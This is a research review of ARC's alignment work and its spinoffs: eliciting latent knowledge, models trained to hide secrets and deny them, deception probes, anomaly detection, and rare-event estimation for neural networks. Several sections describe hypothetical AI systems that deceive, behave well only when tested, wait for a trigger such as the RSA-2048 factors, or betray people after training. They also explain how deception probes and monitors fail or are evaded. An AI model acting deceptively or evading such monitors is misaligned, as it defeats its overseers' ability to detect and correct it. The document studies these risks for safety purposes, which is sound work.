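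The next experiments used training data with few or no bad examples, which is what someone looking for rare sabotage would have. The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, every method but one had an AUROC of 0.75 or lower. The exception, a probe trained on a separate set of easy statements about which number is larger, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

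Finally, they mixed maths problems with political questions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident on both. Their post on the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the method related to ICM marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

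The two approaches that seemed promising were combining many probes and mixing labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones. Each helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. ARC had given a similar reason for wanting a method that works in the worst case. The study does not cover models that deliberately interfere with attempts to question them.

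### Models that keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to conceal a secret word in a guessing game. Each model gives hints about its word but never states it. The word never appears in the training data either, so the model has to infer it.

Asking the models directly for the secret word never worked. One technique takes activations from partway through the network and converts them into the word they would predict next. Its best guess was right at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models, and one of its top five guesses was right for 75%. But a second language model that just read the hints got the word for 95%. Good hints reveal the word, so the game is a weak test of whether finding it requires looking inside the model.

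Cywiński and Ryd, working with a larger team, made the test harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They kept the word game and added models that follow a coded instruction and models that know whether the user is a man or a woman. All were trained to deny what they know. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. In the two new settings, the best methods that only manipulated the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations did less well, though they beat the auditor's unaided guesses. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without computing the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it.

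An early draft by Cywiński and colleagues made the activation methods look much better at the word game. They had trained some of the models only on conversations related to the secret, which left unnaturally strong traces in the activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data.

In both studies the auditor lacks one fact that it would understand at once if told, whereas ARC had in mind a predictor whose knowledge people might lack the concepts to express. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that earlier test models fell short in several ways and built one that knows more than its overseer.

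### Probes for deception

Researchers have also used probes to look for lying itself. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on the smallest models did no better than chance. Accuracy was 70 to 80% for models with more than 7 billion parameters, and above 90% for versions trained to reason step by step. The researchers also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, which makes it doubtful that there is a single "lying" signal to monitor.

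Probes that accurately detect one kind of lie are often less accurate on another. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists things that probes have detected by mistake, including negation, writing style and how probable a text is. Some probes give reversed answers when a pattern that went with lying in training goes with honesty in the test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) traces one such reversal to training cases in which the true answer was always the answer the model was supposed to give. It also cites a 2025 finding by Gupta and Jenner that some monitors become highly vulnerable once training rewards a model for evading them. This vulnerability is a serious problem for using a probe as ARC meant to use a reporter, because a powerful search would be looking for plans that the probe approves.

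Results improved with *Telling FIBS* (2026), which describes probes trained on an unusually varied collection of falsehoods. The probes worked well on models lying about a hidden goal, where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. Comparisons between probes and monitors that only read a model's output are still mixed. On the Liars' Bench benchmark, a language model that reads the transcript was the best lie detector overall, but it couldn't catch lies that depend on what the suspect model knows. ELK is about these cases, and they are the best reason for researchers to keep working on activations.

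*The Geometry of Lies* looks for signs that a model knows an answer it denies knowing, rather than signs that it is lying. The method compares the model's average activations when it denies knowing the answer to two kinds of questions, those it can answer and those nobody can. If the activations during a denial suggest that the model does know the answer, the denial is probably a lie.

### How much credit the theory deserves

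Whether a paper cites ARC's report is the easiest evidence to check.

| Work | Cites the 2021 report? | Did the model know more than its overseers? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Yes, as a worst-case version of their own problem | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Mallen and colleagues | Yes, as the approach they extend | Simulated, with easy and hard questions |
| Wen and colleagues | No, but they build on CCS | Yes, on one task |
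| Canavan and colleagues | No, but they cite CCS and the quirky models | Simulated, by withholding labels |
| Cywiński and colleagues, May 2025 | Yes | Only about the secret |
| Cywiński and colleagues, October 2025 | No | About the secret, with a smaller model as auditor |

Citations alone are a poor guide to which experiments grew out of the ELK problem. Cywiński and Ryd cited ARC in their May study but not in the October study that grew out of it. A citation may also just acknowledge a related idea as a courtesy.

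ARC's influence is clearest in the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues designed their tests around the ELK problem, and their detector for unusual activations follows an idea that Christiano published in 2022. Someone might have built similar models without ARC, but probably not with the same emphasis on questions too hard for the overseer.

ARC's influence on CCS is harder to judge. Burns and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussing the work's longer-term impact, but they don't say that the idea came from ARC. They also cite papers from earlier in 2021 on deceptive and untruthful AI, so researchers already had the worry. ARC's report probably did more to sharpen their question than to supply it. ARC had even less influence on ICM. A company that pays for large amounts of human labelling has an obvious reason to look for a substitute, and ICM is connected to ELK mostly through CCS. The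 tools for reading activations came from interpretability research, which has its own history.

The statement of the problem has lasted. *Split Personality Training* (2026) places its method in a line of work that runs from ELK through CCS and the quirky models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses ARC's two reporters to explain why a model should learn to expect better oversight than its trainers can provide. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem and proves that no training strategy can solve it if the strategy doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats ELK as an obstacle that any safety case based on honesty must address, and acknowledges that its own proposal doesn't fully resolve it.

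The experiments also had their own costs. Burns held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the quirky models. A funder that credited the theory with all of these results would be ignoring what it paid the experimenters.

On this evidence, funding the theory produced a concept that other researchers still use five years later, a good share of the quirky-model work and a small share of everything else. That is a respectable return but weak support for patient funding. The concept was in the report ARC published in the year it was founded, so a funder who paid for only that year would have got most of this spillover.

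## ARC's search for mechanistic estimates, 2022 to 2026

Through their game of builder and breaker, ARC's researchers had worked out how a reporter might learn to predict what people would believe, but not how to tell from the inside of a network that this had happened. From 2022 they worked on that question. They wanted a mathematical explanation of why a network behaves as it does, good enough to predict behaviour nobody had seen yet. By late 2026 they could beat random testing on some networks with random weights, but they hadn't fully explained any network that had learned something interesting.

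### Arguments that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often make good estimates of things they can't prove. One example is how often twin primes occur, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one pair (n, n + 2) in 430 would be twin primes. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, which doubles the estimate. Allowing for multiples of 3 then lowers it by a quarter. The corrections for larger primes get steadily smaller, and the estimate settles at about one pair in 325.

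In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether this kind of reasoning could be turned into a general method. A heuristic argument is a structured argument that estimates a quantity without proof, and people can revise it when someone points out structure it missed, as with the even numbers here. ARC was interested in neural networks rather than primes. When Filan (2023) interviewed Xu for the podcast AXRP, they discussed the hope that formal heuristic arguments would mathematically define what it means for something strange to happen inside a network.

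The plan rests on ARC's no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a network does something that simple reasoning about its weights wouldn't predict, there must be a structural reason that someone could in principle point out. David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, found this at least somewhat plausible for mathematics. He was more frightened by the task of writing a formal language for every heuristic argument, which he thought would itself be a revolutionary achievement. By the time he left, ARC had set that project aside to focus on neural networks.

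### Two uses for an explanation

ARC first planned to use explanations of a network's behavior for mechanistic anomaly detection, which Matolcsi describes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Suppose an AI has guarded the diamond in ARC's vault many times, always honestly. An explanation of why the camera keeps showing a diamond would depend on the diamond being there. If the AI later stole the diamond and tampered with the camera, the picture would look the same but have a different cause. A detector that compared the network's activations with the usual explanation could raise an alarm, even if no person understood the trick.

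The second use was low-probability estimation. Suppose an AI does something catastrophic once in 100,000 runs, and its developers can test it only 10,000 times. They have a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and they would almost certainly see none if the rate were one in a trillion. ARC hoped to tell these cases apart by analysing the network, and then to train the network until the estimated rate was acceptably low.

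ARC tried the second idea in its first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. The task was to estimate how often a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, would produce a particular unlikely word-piece next. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, explained in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that ARC's white-box methods, which use the network's internal activations, did better than plain random sampling. But they did worse than more sophisticated black-box methods based on importance sampling.

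Importance sampling favours inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for this by giving them less weight. An input made a thousand times as common as usual counts for a thousandth as much. The method depends on finding such inputs, which could be very hard if a model has learned to wait for an unusual signal. That importance sampling beat ARC's methods therefore doesn't show that it would do so in the case ARC cares about most. Still, Matolcsi was right to call the paper a negative result for ARC's methods, as he did in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), another of his posts on the agenda.

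### The matching sampling principle

ARC changed its target in 2025. Until then its researchers had wanted good mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a model's behaviour deduced from its internal structure, but they had no standard for when one was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the standard that a method should do at least as well as running the network on random inputs, given the same amount of computation.

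Knowing a network's structure could make it easier to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a catastrophic output, while measuring the conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total. These figures are rough, since a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event, but a few times as many would make a miss unlikely.

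The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always at least keep up with sampling, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. Let M be a type of network and θ its parameters. The network takes a context c and a random input x, and outputs a number. The aim is to estimate the average output over all x, for a context chosen at random. The conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator G such that, for any parameters θ, there is an explanation π with these properties:

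- The length of π is O(|θ|), so it is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the parameters.
- For any tolerance ε, G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time needed to run the network once.
- The mean squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

In symbols, the third condition is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

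These limits match the time and error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs. If the output is yes or no with roughly even odds, the estimator's typical error must be no more than half a percentage point.

The context is there to prevent cheating. If the estimator had to answer only one question about a network, the explanation could just contain the answer. An explanation that is no longer than the network can't list the answers to every possible question, so it has to capture something more general.

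Because some networks contain patterns that nobody can summarise, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends on just ten of them, in no particular pattern. Knowing which ten matter still leaves 1,024 cases to check, and an estimator with time for 512 of them will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that a method good enough for circuits like this will do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure. Nobody has proved this, and most of the practical value of the research depends on it.

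An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture. In this version, one algorithm trains the network while another monitors the training and builds the explanation, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC researcher Mike Winer gives a reason for monitoring the training in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If training produced a network like that, nobody could understand it by studying the finished weights, but someone who had watched its structure form piece by piece might.

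### What "mechanistic" is supposed to rule out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour that has been examined.

Suppose a network accepts 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The network is then run on 100 of these inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would suggest that the average is probably close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it had checked, which puts the average at 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It could give a higher estimate only if it had an explanation for the pattern.

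The rule looks perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that might behave well whenever people are likely to be testing it, because then the tested cases differ from the rest. Winer extends the rule to every part of a network, and to anything complicated researchers build from those parts. He wants to break a model into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous alone and can't "conspire against you" together.

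### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most successful mechanistic method is cumulant propagation, which first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper. It works on multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function to each sum. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

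The method tracks summary statistics called cumulants instead of sending sample inputs through the network. The first cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second are their variances and covariances. The third and higher cumulants measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

If two neurons have independent inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their outputs after ReLU each have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer subtracts half the second output from the first, which gives a value with a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.43. The simplest way to estimate this neuron's average output after another ReLU is to assume that this value is also normally distributed. That gives 0.37, but the true answer is 0.32.

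The error arises because the sum isn't normally distributed. In a wide network each sum has hundreds of terms and is much closer to normal, so the same approximation works better. Using third and higher cumulants corrects more of the remaining error but requires tracking many more quantities. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs, 17 million triples and 4 billion groups of four.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC worked out which cumulants matter. They found a compact way to store those of third order and above, which saves a factor roughly equal to the width of the network. Through error analysis, they also identified two necessary changes to the method. When they removed these changes, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

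Researchers studying how uncertainty passes through networks had published the basic idea by 1999, as formulas for means and variances, and later added formulas for covariances. Wu and colleagues made a substantial advance by extending the method to cumulants of any order and proving how accurate it is.

### Results on random networks

The first problem ARC solved in its new framework was estimating the chance that a random direction in a high-dimensional space lies on the right side of every one of a set of random flat boundaries through the centre. ARC's method takes the boundaries one at a time and replaces the condition of being on the right side of all the boundaries so far with the simple polynomial that best approximates it. A similar approach works for the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and for the permanent (a quantity like the determinant) of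 a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. ARC later developed this approach into fairly general methods for estimating the averages of random products.

Random neural networks were harder. Wu and colleagues assumed a fixed number of layers, normally distributed inputs and weights, and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. They proved that the basic method matches sampling for these networks, up to a constant factor. The compact version is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width if the required accuracy is high enough.

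They also tested ReLU networks that were 256 neurons wide. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, adding fourth-order cumulants made the method worse than sampling. The method's advantage is also smaller so far in running time than in arithmetic, because minor operations take up most of the time in ARC's code.

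The most encouraging result for safety involves rare events. Wu and colleagues made the last layer output whether a value exceeded a threshold, and gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. It remained more accurate than the alternatives for events as rare as about 1 in 57 million. ARC's white-box methods had not beaten every alternative in small transformers, but this test used a random network, which is much easier to analyse, and the competing methods may have been different.

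Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, Wu and colleagues could use them to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees stop applying once training changes the weights.

ARC has studied one case in which training is part of the problem from the start. The network has a single, very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, and only the outgoing weights are trained. Cumulant propagation can fail here because training may make the high-order cumulants matter most. ARC instead puts a polynomial description of the network into the explanation π and calculates the cumulants of the output from it. This leads to an infinite sum, which ARC could handle by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input. In 2025 ARC called this substantial progress rather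 than a solution.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened the problem to outsiders again, this time with automatic scoring. It ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition company AIcrowd. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each final neuron within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. The organisers allowed any method but expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

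| Round | Width | Hidden layers | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | Variants of ARC's third-order method, combined with learned networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | A third-order method was about tenth while the round was open |

The organisers' expectation proved wrong in Phase 1. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), one contestant's survey of the published methods, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. Such methods couldn't compete with sampling at that depth because small errors in the estimated averages pass from layer to layer without dying out. Several teams found that the mechanistic estimates were more useful as an aid to sampling. One team used them to work out how far a sample's middle layers differed from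 their true average, then corrected the final answer for the difference, which improved it by a factor of 2.4.

The survey covers only published work. The leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, but their makers had not explained how they worked. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) does confirm that the best methods tended to be based on sampling.

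For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, and said they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the error grows with (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant. The change cut L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which would reduce the error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500 if the conjecture holds. The change seems to have helped, since *Everything we tried* (2026), by the one-person team 504aldo, reported ranking about tenth with a third-order method that used a quarter of the permitted arithmetic. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the winners were due on 15 November.

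None of this refutes the MSP, because contestants may not have found the right method for deep networks. But Phase 1 was a fair test of whether people could find one within a few weeks, and modern AI systems are deep as well as wide. Changing the network's shape so that a favoured method does better is reasonable for research, but success in Phase 2 would then be weaker evidence than success in Phase 1 would have been.

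The contest was partly an experiment in using AI for mathematics. The organisers encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, to find out how much progress AI could make by repeatedly improving a measurable score. Some contestants made a lot of progress this way. One Phase 1 contestant said in the survey that AI agents had done most of the work and that he had been "kind of worthless".

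ARC wants ideas it can extend to trained networks, which a better score doesn't necessarily provide, so it offered separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the methods that most improved its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that it is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models. Unlike the ELK contest, where people had to judge every proposal, this one could rank thousands of entries automatically, but people still had to decide which entries had taught ARC something.

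### What ARC's researchers say is missing

In the full plan Winer describes, ARC would watch a network's training, turn each new piece of structure into advice for an estimator, estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network until that estimate was small enough. He openly says that much of what this requires doesn't exist.

He admits that his post doesn't fully convey what "mechanistic" means. This would matter a great deal if someone claimed to have proved or refuted the MSP in general, but it matters less for random networks, where researchers can agree that a particular method is mechanistic.

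The gap in understanding learned structure is more serious. Winer's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compressed description. The AI AlphaZero learned board games without human examples, so a short program containing the rules and the learning method could in principle reproduce it. Running that program would take far too long, so the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. He calls many of these thoughts half-baked, and blames the lack of "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He writes that solving some simple examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

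ARC keeps a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo, one of which has 432 parameters. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

For anomaly detection, ARC lacks even a precise conjecture. Winer has no idea how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC does either, although many of his colleagues still believe it is possible. ARC has mostly set the problem aside for now. It has also spent little time on how to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on what behaviour to train a model towards. Winer considers the question of what behaviour to train towards the most neglected part of the agenda.

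### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC very sceptical of its larger plans and published his reasons in 2025. ARC recommended his posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections. He wrote them before ARC published the MSP, so some of his criticisms apply to an earlier version of the agenda.

The objection he found most daunting concerns facts that a network has merely picked up from its data. A language model that sees "Barack" will probably continue with "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became famous, so an explanation of the model's behavior has to take the fact as given. But the explanation is useless for safety if it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. ARC had no clear way to separate these two kinds of assumption.

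ARC hoped that a scoring rule would direct the search towards whatever was worth explaining, but Matolcsi saw problems with this too. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. If the rule rewarded deeper explanations, the search could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's deception.

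Hilton conceded in reply that any realistic use in alignment would face this problem, but he thought it would be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation. He thought the best case for the research rested on the more modest goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something.

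Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything about a system that consists only of computation. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out games. It would accept facts without explanation only when they concern outside data, and it would prefer simple ones. A simple fact would be that "Obama" follows "Barack", while the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

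This is an improvement because it removes the vague boundary that worried Matolcsi, but it does so by making the first task much harder, as Christiano acknowledged. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail, so the best-informed critic has not evaluated the new answer.

ARC has largely conceded the objections to anomaly detection. Matolcsi imagined a robber who attacks a vault holding a diamond with a swarm of nanobots, which the AI honestly shoots down with its own. The diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training, so a detector might well raise a false alarm. A detector could also miss a scheming AI's betrayal. If the AI behaved well in training because that helped it gain power, and later betrays people for the same reason, its motive has arguably not changed.

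ARC replied with a different test for tampering, which was to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether two cameras still agreed. If the AI had planned to fool the cameras, one might then show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the plan was honest, removing half the actions might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi liked the idea but raised an objection that ARC had no answer to. The test fails if the thief is also tampering with the cameras, because half a defence would then leave only one camera working.

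Matolcsi's objections to low-probability estimation apply to the example of three independent conditions. He supposes that an AI turns dangerous only when a message is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in one of every 5,000 messages. All three coincide about once in 125 billion messages if they are independent, but once in 5,000 if they always occur together. The true rate depends on the people writing the messages, so nobody can find it by analyzing the network. ARC replied that an estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi never worked out what that meant in more than a year at ARC.

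Matolcsi also borrowed an example from Christiano, in which an AI could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Any test inputs that people can write in advance have at most a minuscule chance of containing those factors, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to affect training. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

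He wrote that a bigger worry than any of these obstacles was that ARC didn't know what any of its planned algorithms would look like. ARC now has working code and proofs for random networks, but it still doesn't know what the algorithms would look like for anomaly detection or for most of what training adds to a network.

Soon after joining ARC, he volunteered to write about its plans for the public, and the others supported him. He put it off for more than a year because he never learned to describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. If a full-time colleague couldn't do this, a grantmaker with a few days to assess the programme would have had little chance. The MSP makes the programme easier to judge from outside, because people can understand the question "does it beat sampling?" without sharing the whole vision.

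### Christiano's forecast

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he planned to focus on its research for the next six months. He estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and saw ARC's approach as the most promising backup.

He divided the plan into two bets. He thought it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He gave about a 10% chance to the most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions about a model that sampling can't answer. Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance, so the newer results don't seem to have raised expectations much, though there is now less time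 left.

Counting smaller benefits as well, Christiano thought ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A funder could accept a 90% chance of failure for a reduction of that size, but the estimate depends heavily on his judgment of how much success would help.

He also wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in 2027. He didn't put a number on that probability. For illustration, if half of all failures would become obvious in that time, a year without an obvious failure would raise the chance of success from 10% to 18%. If only one in five would, the chance would rise to just 12%, and a funder would learn very little from the absence of an obvious failure.

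This is closer to a stopping condition than anything ARC offered after the ELK report. It has an approximate date, and ARC has said what would count against it. Christiano is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. ARC also told contestants that if adequate algorithms for random networks don't exist, it wants to find out soon and give up on the project. But neither statement commits ARC to ending the programme on a particular date, and researchers who have failed to find an algorithm can always hope that one more idea will produce it.

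AI could shorten the wait for results. ARC's researchers already relied heavily on AI, and Christiano was hiring someone to automate more of the work. The MSP is well suited to automation because it breaks down into problems with clear tests, such as beating sampling on a new type of network. AI seems less likely to help quickly where ARC hasn't yet worked out what to ask, as with anomaly detection. Faster mathematics would also reveal failures sooner, which a funder should welcome.

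### Who paid, and whether METR counts

The UK government's AI Security Institute funded ARC's work on random networks through its Alignment Project. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the grant but don't state its size or ARC's reporting requirements. Wu also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, and Winer acknowledged support from the Institute for Advanced Study and the US Department of Energy. Public money therefore helped pay for these results, whereas ARC might have struggled to justify its earlier, less definite agenda to a government.

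The programme has been small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work on it full time, though Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly. The contest added $150,000 in prizes, less than ARC paid for ELK proposals in 2022.

ARC's best-known offshoot is METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do. It began as a team called ARC Evals and later became independent. According to Matolcsi, its work was completely separate from the theorists', and the two groups shared an organisation only for convenience. If so, METR didn't result from ARC's theoretical work. A donor who gave ARC general support while both teams were there could reasonably count METR as a return on that gift, but not as evidence that funding years of theory works.
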